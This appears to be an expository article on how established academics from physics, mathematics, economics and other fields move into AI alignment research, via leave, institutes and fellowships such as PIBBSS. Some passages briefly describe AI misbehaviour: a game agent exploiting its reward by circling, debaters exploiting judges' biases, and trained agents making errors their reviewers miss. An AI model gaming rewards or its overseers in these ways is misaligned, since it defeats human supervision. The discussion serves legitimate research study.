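# Established academics who move into AI alignment research from other fields

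## Who moves from another academic field into AI alignment, and by what routes?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Builders have to turn what they want into something a computer can measure, and the measure rarely captures all of it. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The reward did not depend on winning, and the boat went round in circles. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who now works on alignment, discussed the case with Patel in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (2025). Hadfield said that reward was easy to fix, but that nobody can foresee and fix every such gap.

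Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "alignment". Hadfield had heard Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, define it as doing what the designer or owner intended, and thought this too narrow. In Hadfield's view, buyers will refuse an AI agent that does not do its job, and the harder cases are those that affect everyone else, such as whether agents that set prices or sign contracts follow the rules against fraud and price-fixing that markets depend on. If alignment includes these cases, lawyers and economists have an obvious claim to a place in the field. Under the narrower definition, the work looks more like engineering, and outsiders with mathematical skills have the clearest claim. MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety, reports that strong candidates for its theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics,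 formal philosophy and economic theory.

Many of the people who enter alignment from such fields are students. An established academic is a researcher in a field other than AI who has a faculty post or a substantial publication record. This excludes doctoral students and most postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate). The distinction matters because a professor who changes field has a permanent job to lose, but also has ways to try the new field without giving up that job.

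### Tenure, sabbatical and leave of absence

Tenure is an indefinite academic appointment that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a whole programme, according to the American Association of University Professors' *Tenure*. The modern American form goes back to a 1940 statement of principles. Tenure protects professors who take up an unfashionable subject, but not if they stop turning up for work, so they need the university's permission to work elsewhere for a time.

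A sabbatical is a period away from teaching, usually paid by the university, after which the professor returns. Windward Community College's *Sabbatical leave procedures for faculty* set out typical terms of twelve months at half pay or six months at full pay, followed by at least as long back at work. Some universities also restrict what professors may do during the leave. Bay Path University's *Sabbatical Leave of Absence* rules out a paid full-time job outside teaching unless, among other conditions, it directly benefits the person's professional growth. Professors there must return for at least a year or repay the money. A sabbatical therefore suits a stay at a research institute better than a salaried job at an AI company.

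Professors who want to keep their salaried job usually take a leave of absence, a period, usually unpaid, during which they work elsewhere and the university holds their post open. Tulane University's *Academic Leaves of Absence* limits most types of leave to a semester or a year, and a professor who stays away longer without an extension may lose the post without formal proceedings. Michigan State University's *Faculty Handbook* also gives a year as the usual limit, and treats a professor who fails to return within a reasonable time, without good cause, as having resigned. Both universities are American and other institutions' rules differ, but a year is not long to learn a new field and produce work in it.

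In October 2026, thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how AI is affecting their profession. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their nonbinding recommendations to departments, which include flexible leave policies and joint appointments so that faculty and students can move more easily between universities and other employers.

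### The routes, from a short visit to resignation

Workshops and research visits require the least commitment. From 3 November to 12 December 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a "focus period" of talks and discussion on the mathematics of AI safety. Its organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, wrote in *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject". They made it a primary aim to articulate guiding questions for these mathematicians.

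The programme gives a fair idea of what a visiting mathematician would encounter. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, lectured on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent in an unknown environment. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Several talks covered singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to describe how models such as neural networks learn. Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took questions on the research landscape, and another session was about making sense of the rival alignment agendas. The programme is evidence that such talks were available and that there was some interest in them, but it doesn't show how many people later changed their research.

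Visits of this kind are getting longer. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, announced in September 2026, plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with people who build the most advanced models. According to Hemmadi in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026), it starts with US$10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. The institute will hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as a university mathematics department does, Be Giant reported in *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), but it will publish through lecture notes and blogs where peer review would be too slow. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, has also listed a winter school on neural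 networks, with two of the new institute's people among the organisers. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which plans a visitor programme and wants researchers from mathematics, economics and law as well as computer science.

A professor can also take up alignment without taking leave or changing employers, since tenured professors largely choose their own research topics. At the University of Toronto, Yevgeny Liokumovich taught a graduate course in autumn 2026 called "Mathematics for AI Safety" (Fields Institute, *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*), with room for 60 students. At Cornell, undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and faculty work in groups of three to six in a mathematics laboratory whose topics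 include AI safety, automated theorem proving and the mathematical foundations of machine learning. Shifts like these are often partial, and they are easy to miss because the professor's title and university stay the same.

Hadfield went further and took a university post in AI alignment. She earned a doctorate in economics and a law degree, both from Stanford, and her early work was on contracts and bargaining. She taught at Berkeley and Toronto, then spent about 17 years at the University of Southern California in both law and economics. In 2018 she returned to Toronto, by then working on AI, partly to collaborate with computer scientists at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre. She joined Johns Hopkins University on 1 July 2024, as she announced in *Hadfield joining Johns Hopkins University* (2024). The Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield* gives her title as Bloomberg Distinguished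 Professor of AI Alignment and Governance, a post held across the university's school of government and its engineering school.

The change took years, though Hadfield had some advantages. Hadfield already knew from economics the mathematics of agents pursuing goals, which AI research also uses, and had two sons in computer science who answered what Hadfield, talking to Patel, called "every stupid question". Hadfield does not write code and relies on students and postdocs to build systems, but insists on understanding how they work, and runs boot camps for colleagues from economics, law and political science who want to do the same. Hadfield at first kept a post at Toronto after moving to Johns Hopkins. *Gillian Hadfield*, a profile from Schmidt Sciences, which funds Hadfield's research, describes the Johns Hopkins professor as on leave from Toronto.

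Few universities have created chairs with "alignment" in the title, and most academics who want dedicated time to work on alignment have to look for a fellowship. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the best-known programme for people from other disciplines. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a residency with a track partly for established academics considering a sabbatical.

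Besides taking a fellowship, an academic can take a job at an AI company while keeping their university post. The Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman did this in July 2026, taking leave to work on safety at OpenAI shortly after winning the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. His stated reason, reported in Nichols's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026), was that the best place to work on AI safety is inside a machine learning laboratory.

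A professor who joins an AI company has not necessarily moved into alignment. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) describes companies hiring from philosophy, economics and public policy departments. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. They study how AI affects jobs, a question about society's response to AI systems that can be studied without asking whether the systems do what people intend. News stories about professors leaving for AI companies tend not to distinguish between joining a company and moving into alignment.

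Resignation is the last step, and the only one that gives up the right to return. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a long absence. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and is its chief science officer, but the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan* still lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins.

### Jared Kaplan's advice on recruiting physicists

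Five years before Anthropic was founded, Kaplan advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) on how to bring physicists into the field. On 24 May 2016, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, spoke to Kaplan, then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins, about whether physicists might take up AI research, especially research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), record one physicist's impressions of his discipline rather than survey results, but they are unusually specific about why professors stay where they are.

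Kaplan expected people to become less open to changing fields as they became more senior. In Kaplan's view, undergraduates and new graduate students were the most likely to consider a change because they were more idealistic and more receptive to new ideas, but their talent was hard to judge. By the end of a doctorate, talent was easier to judge, but people were less willing to move. Kaplan thought senior physicists might attend a conference on AI safety but would probably not want to change their own focus.

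The notes also list people's usual reasons for leaving academic physics: better pay than a postdoc's, more practical work, or a clearer good effect on the world. Better pay than a postdoc's means little to a tenured professor. That leaves the appeal to doing good, but Kaplan expected physicists to be hard to persuade that research on AI risk does much good.

Physicists were doubtful partly because they did not, by default, think the work was important. Few knew enough about it to engage with the technical arguments or saw a reason to learn more. They had also seen other research agendas win prominent backers and then turn out to rest on false or misread results, so papers and famous supporters would not impress them. They might also wonder why anyone was recruiting physicists rather than computer scientists.

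Physicists also faced obstacles unrelated to belief. Those known to want to leave the field suffer for it, junior people most of all. There was no standard place to look for jobs outside the field, so people found them through friends. Money did less to move scientists than a funder might hope, because they tend to apply for grants that let them carry on with essentially the same projects. Kaplan thought only tens or hundreds of millions of dollars could draw scientists into a chosen area.

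Kaplan's main proposal was a two-day conference, which could be run in two ways. The funder could invite a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones and make the case to them all at once. Or it could first hold a meeting for senior physicists and persuade some of them, who would then present the subject at a second meeting for juniors. In the second design, the professors would lend their credibility but stay in physics. The organisers could then help anyone who wanted to switch, for example with a fellowship, a scholarship to study machine learning or an introduction to an employer. Kaplan warned that a conference to recruit people out of their field would strike many as odd, and that it might attract too few people or fail to convince those who came.

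Large research grants were another option. Kaplan pointed to the investor Jim Simons, who was offering groups of professors $2.5 million a year for four to seven years to create or revive a subfield. The money paid for postdocs and summer schools and gave others the impression that the subject had a future. The cheapest idea was a prestigious summer programme for undergraduates that would look good on a résumé and offer a clear path to jobs in machine learning.

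Kaplan's career fits the advice only loosely. He left for AI after about 15 years in academic physics, and worked at OpenAI on the language model GPT-3 and the coding model Codex before moving to Anthropic. Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, describes Anthropic as a safety and research company whose founders expected AI's effects to rival those of the industrial revolution. But he was an assistant professor when he gave the advice, not one of the senior figures he expected to stay put, and the case for taking AI seriously was much easier to make by 2021 than in 2016.

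Recruiting academics to alignment has become easier since 2016. Kaplan thought then that most physicists would need persuading that the subject mattered, whereas in 2025 the Sydney organisers assumed that many mathematicians were already interested and worried about where to direct that interest. The funder's approach has also changed. It now pays for a new mathematics institute in the Bay Area aimed at faculty, the group Kaplan thought least likely to move. However, the institute asks them for a semester rather than a change of career, and its opening budget is at the bottom of the range that Kaplan thought might redirect a field.

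### How many academics have moved

Nobody appears to have published a count of alignment researchers by earlier field or seniority in 2025 or 2026, and the number of established academics who have moved is unknown. The closest data come from *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security that asked its participants about their backgrounds. About half held academic positions, and over a quarter did research in industry. Their expertise was mostly in machine learning and computer science. They most often had five to ten years of experience in their main area, followed by three to five years.

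Those answers suggest, but do not establish, that the field consists of fairly young specialists in computing. The participants were only part of the field, and they gave their present area of expertise. A physicist who had spent six years on neural networks could truthfully have answered "machine learning" and "5–10 years", and the totals would not show the change of field. The individual cases have the opposite bias, because newspapers report a Fields medallist's new job but not the sabbatical a professor spends on alignment before going back to number theory.

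## Does expertise from other fields help with AI alignment?

An established academic might bring general technical ability to alignment, knowledge of a subject that alignment researchers lack, or a theory that nobody has yet applied to AI. Any of these could help even if the others do not. For example, a psychologist who knows how to run experiments on human judgement may be useful even if physicists turn out to have no particular aptitude for alignment. Advocates of recruitment tend not to distinguish between these kinds of contribution.

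### Wentworth's argument for recruiting physicists

John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, made the best-known case for technical ability in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He accused most of the field of "streetlighting", which means working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter most. He assumed this was true, linking to other posts that argue for it, and focused on why it happens and whom the field should recruit instead.

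Part of Wentworth's explanation is selection. He imagined two newcomers, each with a few months to spend on a problem. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot trust the sensors they use to check it. She learns why this is hard, makes no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and soon has small results. Funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily tell whether they matter for human survival, so Bob stays. Across a whole field, this leaves most people working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

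Wentworth thought people also avoid the hard part of a problem of their own accord. Someone who sees nowhere to begin goes back to something easier within seconds and finds a justification afterwards. Someone who sees a way to start keeps working, and is less likely to lose funding for lack of progress. In Wentworth's experience, physicists were the most likely to see a way to start. He put the necessary level of skill at roughly that of a physics postdoc and had found no substitute for years of technical study. He meant ability rather than a credential (he has only an undergraduate degree himself). He thought most recruits fell short of this level because they came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible.

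Selection and flinching are both plausible, and neither is unique to alignment. Wentworth's argument about physicists is weaker because it relies on people he had met, notably at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory whose participants had already chosen to work on hard problems. They show that some physicists see ways to approach such problems, but not that most would, or that those approaches make progress. One of ILIAD's organisers disliked the essay's blanket dismissal of mainstream work and expected theory to produce results only by engaging with that work.

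Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had recruited for AI safety in France, replied that recruiting for raw ability had already failed. He had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of designing AI systems that accept correction, and aimed it at International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The people who later did well in the field were those who already cared about the problem, knew the field's writings and shared their work online, rather than these top students.

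Segerie's experience is a poor test of Wentworth's claim because students have done much less research than physics postdocs, as Segerie partly conceded. But it counts against selecting people on ability alone. It also fits what Jared Kaplan expected in 2016, that it would be hard to persuade physicists that the work mattered.

One reader who later reviewed the essay found its account of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity. Another reviewer wrote that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of researchers in the MATS programme, and that much of what he called streetlighting was "correct prioritization by tractability".

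The point about tractability is serious, because a problem ten times as important as another is still the worse choice for a researcher who is a hundred times less likely to solve it. Wentworth allowed that the easy problems might be the right ones. His conclusion also depends on the claim that solving them would do little to make superintelligent systems safe, and he left the argument for that claim to the posts he linked.

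### What AI's research ability changes

Wentworth wrote before AI models could do much research mathematics. By the middle of 2026, they had settled open problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. For example, they disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Models have since advanced much further in mathematics, and they also do research-level calculations in physics. There is now less reason to recruit professors into alignment for their ability to carry out long derivations.

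Judgement about what to work on may have kept more of its value. Resolution, a non-profit alignment research organisation launched in June 2026, is betting heavily on automated research. But its founders wrote that deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run takes tacit knowledge gained through long experience, and that models did not yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. They planned to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. They also hoped to collect data from these experts to improve the models' judgement, so the experts' advantage may not last.

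Automated research also needs people who can check it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that training pushes AI agents towards work that reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones reviewers miss. These mistakes may not look like human ones, and copies of the same model may share them. An expert reader is more likely to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound. However, Bowkis and colleagues also expect some AI-written solutions to rest on arguments that no human can evaluate.

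Experts' immediate sense of how to approach a problem, which Wentworth valued in physicists, can also mislead them. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The proof surprised a mathematician who had spent years on the conjecture. Since 1935, everyone working on the subject had started by translating it into probability. This seemed so natural that they missed a better route, which the model found by skipping that step.

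The argument that skills from other fields help with alignment now mostly favours people with good judgement about which problems matter and which results to believe, and a doctorate in physics is only indirect evidence of that judgement.

### Social scientists and human judges

One argument for recruiting academics from other fields is that they may know things that alignment researchers don't, so they can contribute without being cleverer. Many alignment methods learn from human judgements and depend on their quality. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that machine learning researchers seldom have the training to measure how good people's judgements are. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who wrote it while at OpenAI, wanted psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to run the experiments.

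Irving and Askell's main example was debate, the method Wentworth later gave to Bob. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, a human judge picks the more truthful and useful side, and training rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, people could use debate to supervise systems that know more than they do. But a biased judge would reward debaters for exploiting the bias. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the verdicts of good judges and worsen those of poor ones, but they did not know whether most people were good or poor judges.

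AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. The experimenter has to know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters also need practice. Otherwise, an honest debater might win only because the opponent was bad at lying.

In their prototype, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles the debaters drew and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the dispute to an area so small that one pixel could settle it. But the judge could spoil the game by asking both debaters to list details quickly, which is hard for a human liar and might not be for a machine.

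"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists," by Irving and Askell, describes a debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the expert who was lying. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge of the next debate ask questions throughout, and they cited such problems as a reason to involve people who design experiments professionally.

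AI systems can now do the debating, but researchers still need people to test how well humans judge. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Their judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of verdicts changed from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after consultancy.

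*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The researchers told people that a model was usually but not always right, and tested two simple aids: reading arguments for both answers, and getting the model's guidance on how to check its claims online. Neither helped overall, although reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. People who did online research became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

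*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment. The researchers recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

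| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for the single judge and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but a single judge was still wrong more than 40% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve judgments further, but combining independent verdicts did. Irving and Askell had asked whether groups would judge better than individuals, which seems hard to answer without an experiment on people. Weaker AI models did not reliably benefit from debate when they replaced the human judge, so developers cannot assume that results from human judges apply to automated ones.

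Persuasive style remains a weakness of debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rhetoric in general. But training a system to win debates could also select for whatever sways the judge.

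Irving and Askell were right that alignment needed experiments on people, but established social scientists may not have had to move into the field to run them. Carro and colleagues work mostly in computer science and AI groups, though a few are at neuroscience institutes. Recchia's co-authors include people from small research companies and computer science departments. A cognitive scientist who looked for the kind of work Irving and Askell described estimated at most two openings a year, for people who could both program and run experiments.

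Demand for expertise from other fields may grow. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls for research on five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what might have happened instead, and too little expertise to check the work. Its co-authors include Irving and Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford.

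### The case for neuroscience

Some advocates of neuroscience hope that studying the brain will show how to give an AI system good motives, as well as how to supervise it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, made this case in a 2022 series on the safety of brain-like AI. He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, which includes the cortex, and a part that supplies innate drives, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that people care about one another partly because some of those drives reward it. If researchers worked out how the drives operate, engineers might be able to write a reward that produced similar concern in an AI system.

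The main objection is that today's leading models do not work like this. A large language model learns from text and then from further training, and has no obvious counterpart to the hypothalamus. Byrnes is preparing for a different kind of AI that someone may build later, so the value of his work depends on whether anyone does. Other critics doubt that studying neurons is the right way to understand motives, much as watching transistors is a poor way to learn arithmetic. Discoveries about how the brain learns could also help companies build more powerful AI before anyone understands its drives.

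### Singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet brought singular learning theory to alignment, where few researchers knew it. He was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne when he first picked up a book by Sumio Watanabe, who created the theory, and he understood little of it. He returned to the book after reading a 2019 paper on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which neural networks improve as they and their training data grow. Timaeus, a research group that applies the theory to alignment, credits Murfet with establishing its research agenda.

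Classical statistics often measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This makes sense if every setting of the parameters produces different behaviour, but in a neural network many settings produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the correct output is always zero, the network is perfect whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. The point where the lines cross is a singularity, which algebraic geometers have tools for studying.

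Watanabe's theory scores each region of parameter settings by its free energy. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it fits the data, favours regions where the free energy is low. For a large number of training examples *n*, the free energy is roughly

*nL* + λ log *n*

Here *L* is the average error per example at the best settings in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the region's effective complexity. Settings with error within a small amount ε of the best occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. *n* examples are enough to distinguish errors down to about 1/*n*, which leaves a volume of about *n*^−λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log *n*. In an ordinary model with *d* parameters, the good settings form a ball around a single best point, and λ is *d*/2. In the two-parameter network above, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, and in a large network it can be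 far below half the parameter count.

Learning can therefore happen in jumps. A simple solution with a small λ is favored while data are scarce. As *n* grows, the error term grows faster than the logarithm, and a more accurate but more complex solution replaces the simple one. For instance, if the complex solution lowers *L* by 0.01 and raises λ by 5, the switch comes at about 4,200 examples.

In work from 2024, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang, Murfet and colleagues looked for stages like these in a language model with about three million parameters. They estimated λ repeatedly over 50,000 training steps and used its changes to divide training into five stages, with boundaries near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The changes in λ coincided with changes in what the model could do. It first learned which words tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later formed the internal parts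 that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. However, standard training is not Bayesian, so the formula does not strictly apply to it. The model was also tiny, though Timaeus has since applied its methods to models with billions of parameters.

Researchers can know when a model acquires a tendency without knowing which tendencies it should have. This gap was one of the main reasons Timaeus teamed up with Irving, by then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and members of the institute's alignment team. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch of their organisation, Sequent, on 15 June 2026. Two weeks after the launch, it changed its name to Resolution because a start-up founded by a friend was already called Sequent, as Irving explained in *We're changing our name*.

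In the launch statement, Resolution's founders wrote that singular learning theory might supply the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not the settings for them. Debate and related methods could supply the settings by giving a signal about how the model should behave. But even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, training might never reach it, and learning theory could help determine whether it does. The founders wanted both groups in one organization because, with superintelligence perhaps a few years away, swapping ideas every six months would be too slow. They also listed other theories they might pursue, including computational mechanics, which comes from physics.

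Coefficient Giving has backed the plan with $160 million, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The safety benefits have yet to appear. The founders wrote that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale, and that all their bets could fail. So far, Murfet has opened a line of research that needed geometry few machine learning researchers know.

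### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, went on leave to OpenAI in 2022 to study what computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve, could contribute to alignment. In *OpenAI!*, he listed three possible projects: how to learn safely when one wrong query might be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a network's output, and how a weak agent can verify a stronger one. His best-known result from OpenAI, a watermark that lets a detector recognise AI-written text, was on a different subject.

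A language model gives each possible next word *i* (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) a probability *p*ᵢ and normally draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the draw with a choice that only looks random. A secret key and the preceding few words determine a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the word with the largest value of *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ). Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The formula gives about 0.40 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so the program picks the second word, even though it is less likely. Over many different contexts, the program picks each word as often as the model would have, so the watermark need not make the writing worse.

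Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers *r*ᵢ. The words in a watermarked text have unusually high values of *r*ᵢ, so the detector adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*ᵢ)) over the text. The average is about 1 per word in ordinary writing and higher in watermarked writing. Detection is more reliable in longer texts, but rewriting a text with another model can remove the signal.

Segerie cited Aaronson's time at OpenAI as evidence against recruiting physicists, calling it streetlighting, or choosing a problem because techniques from his old field applied to it. The criticism is partly fair. Aaronson's method uses standard tools of theoretical computer science, and it would work equally well on a model with terrible aims, so it does nothing to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

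But Aaronson had not presented easy work as a solution to the hard problem. Before he joined OpenAI, he said he wanted a question he might be able to answer, "even just a small one", on which he had an unusual angle. He also counted spam and propaganda among the problems worth working on, and a watermark could help with those. The watermark is useful against misuse, but it did not help answer the three questions he took to OpenAI.

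Complexity theory has contributed more to alignment through Paul Christiano, one of Aaronson's former students. Christiano worked with him on quantum money as an undergraduate at MIT. He started working on AI safety part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing, well before he could have become an established academic, and later left quantum computing to work on safety full-time. Aaronson gives him much of the credit for bringing ideas from complexity theory into alignment, including those behind debate.

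## What do PIBBSS and similar fellowships offer, and what have they achieved?

Daniel Murfet came to alignment partly because Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel scouted him, according to a funding appeal by PIBBSS. Gietelink Oldenziel is a doctoral student in computer science and sits on the PIBBSS board. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021 to bring people and ideas from the sciences that study natural and social systems into alignment research. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name.

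The premise is that brains, ecosystems and societies all produce complex or intelligent behaviour, and that some of what scholars know about them should carry over to AI. One project suggested to the first fellows came from ecology. Places with plenty of energy, such as rainforests, tend to have many species, many of which feed in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them find food more intelligently. The project was to investigate whether cheap computing power would likewise favour many specialised AI services over a few general agents.

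Such comparisons can mislead. For instance, companies choose which AI systems to build, while species evolve without anyone choosing them. In its review of the first fellowship, PIBBSS promised to remain "vigilant about the disanalogies" between natural systems and AI designs, and said it was sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake. Its main safeguard was to pair each expert with an alignment researcher, so that one of them would notice if the comparison did not hold.

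### The first fellowship, in 2022

PIBBSS received 121 applications, interviewed about 40 people and accepted 20. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Only four had encountered technical arguments about AI risk before, and six knew almost nothing about the subject.

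The fellows began with a six-week reading group on AI risk. They then spent 12 weeks on research projects with 14 mentors from alignment, on a stipend of $3,000 a month. They could work from a shared office in Prague or from home, and talks took place roughly every two weeks. An early retreat near Oxford introduced the alignment problem and some of the mathematics of machine learning. At another retreat near Prague, a few weeks before the end, fellows presented their work and asked for criticism.

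The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also believed that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 fellows that would not have happened otherwise, because many of the 12 had known little or nothing about alignment. This makes it likely that the fellows learned something, but it is weaker evidence that they would go on to work in the field, and the organisers said it was largely too early to tell. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six thought the fellowship was a better use of their time and two thought it was an equal one.

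The first year was also a rough test of the premise. About half the projects dealt with general questions about agents, minds and complex systems, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Philosophers and physicists could work on these questions with concepts they already used. Projects that tried to apply other sciences to current machine learning had more trouble. For example, a biologist who wanted to explain a feature of deep learning by analogy with evolution had no precise account of which parts of the two processes correspond. The projects of this kind that did well mostly had fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers acknowledged that the general questions bear less directly on how to make an AI system safe.

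PIBBSS blamed this partly on its own teaching of machine learning, which it judged too weak. It had also attracted few theoretical social scientists, such as legal and political theorists. Its main disappointment was how little the fellows had written by the end of the summer. The organisers thought academic incentives were partly responsible, since fellows who need papers for their careers tend to hold back ideas they could post on a forum straight away. When a reader asked why the review did not link to the research it praised, an organiser replied that some teams were still working, some had submitted papers to academic venues, and some had to consider whether their results were hazardous.

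### Later fellowships and the affiliate programme

In 2023 the organisers tried to get more finished work out of the programme. Fellows wrote reports at the start, middle and end of their projects on their plans and how these might fail. They spent six weeks living and working together in Prague, and finished with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024) describes a cohort of 18 fellows and 11 mentors. On average, the fellows had about three years more research experience than the 2022 fellows, and the typical fellow was a postdoc or near the end of a doctorate.

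The organisers were much happier with the research and thought the programme had led more people into work on AI risk, though they gave no new count. They had both changed the programme and recruited more experienced fellows, so it is hard to know which helped more. Social scientists were still scarce. One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of AI models, and that some might not be useful there.

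In January 2024, PIBBSS began hosting affiliates, who stay for six to twelve months and largely direct their own research. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* offers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for full-time work, but is not actively enrolling new people. PIBBSS also started pairing senior theorists with experienced machine learning engineers, because theorists often have no practice running experiments on AI models. Pairing is a more realistic fix for the weakness of 2022 than a better reading list, since few physicists can become good engineers in three months.

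Two fellowship rounds began in 2026. The first ran in London from June to September, and PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. The second began in Cape Town in November and lasts until February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) planned for about 20 researchers, who receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, a return flight and meals on working days. PrincInt has also advertised two-year postdocs in mathematics for AI safety, run jointly with the Fields Institute in Toronto.

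PrincInt counts 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". Some changed field, such as Jan Kirchner, who went from neuroscience to research at Anthropic and credits the programme with giving him the foundation for the move. But a university job may not involve alignment, and a good postdoc might have found one without the fellowship, so the total is weak evidence of how many careers the programme changed.

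### Three professors

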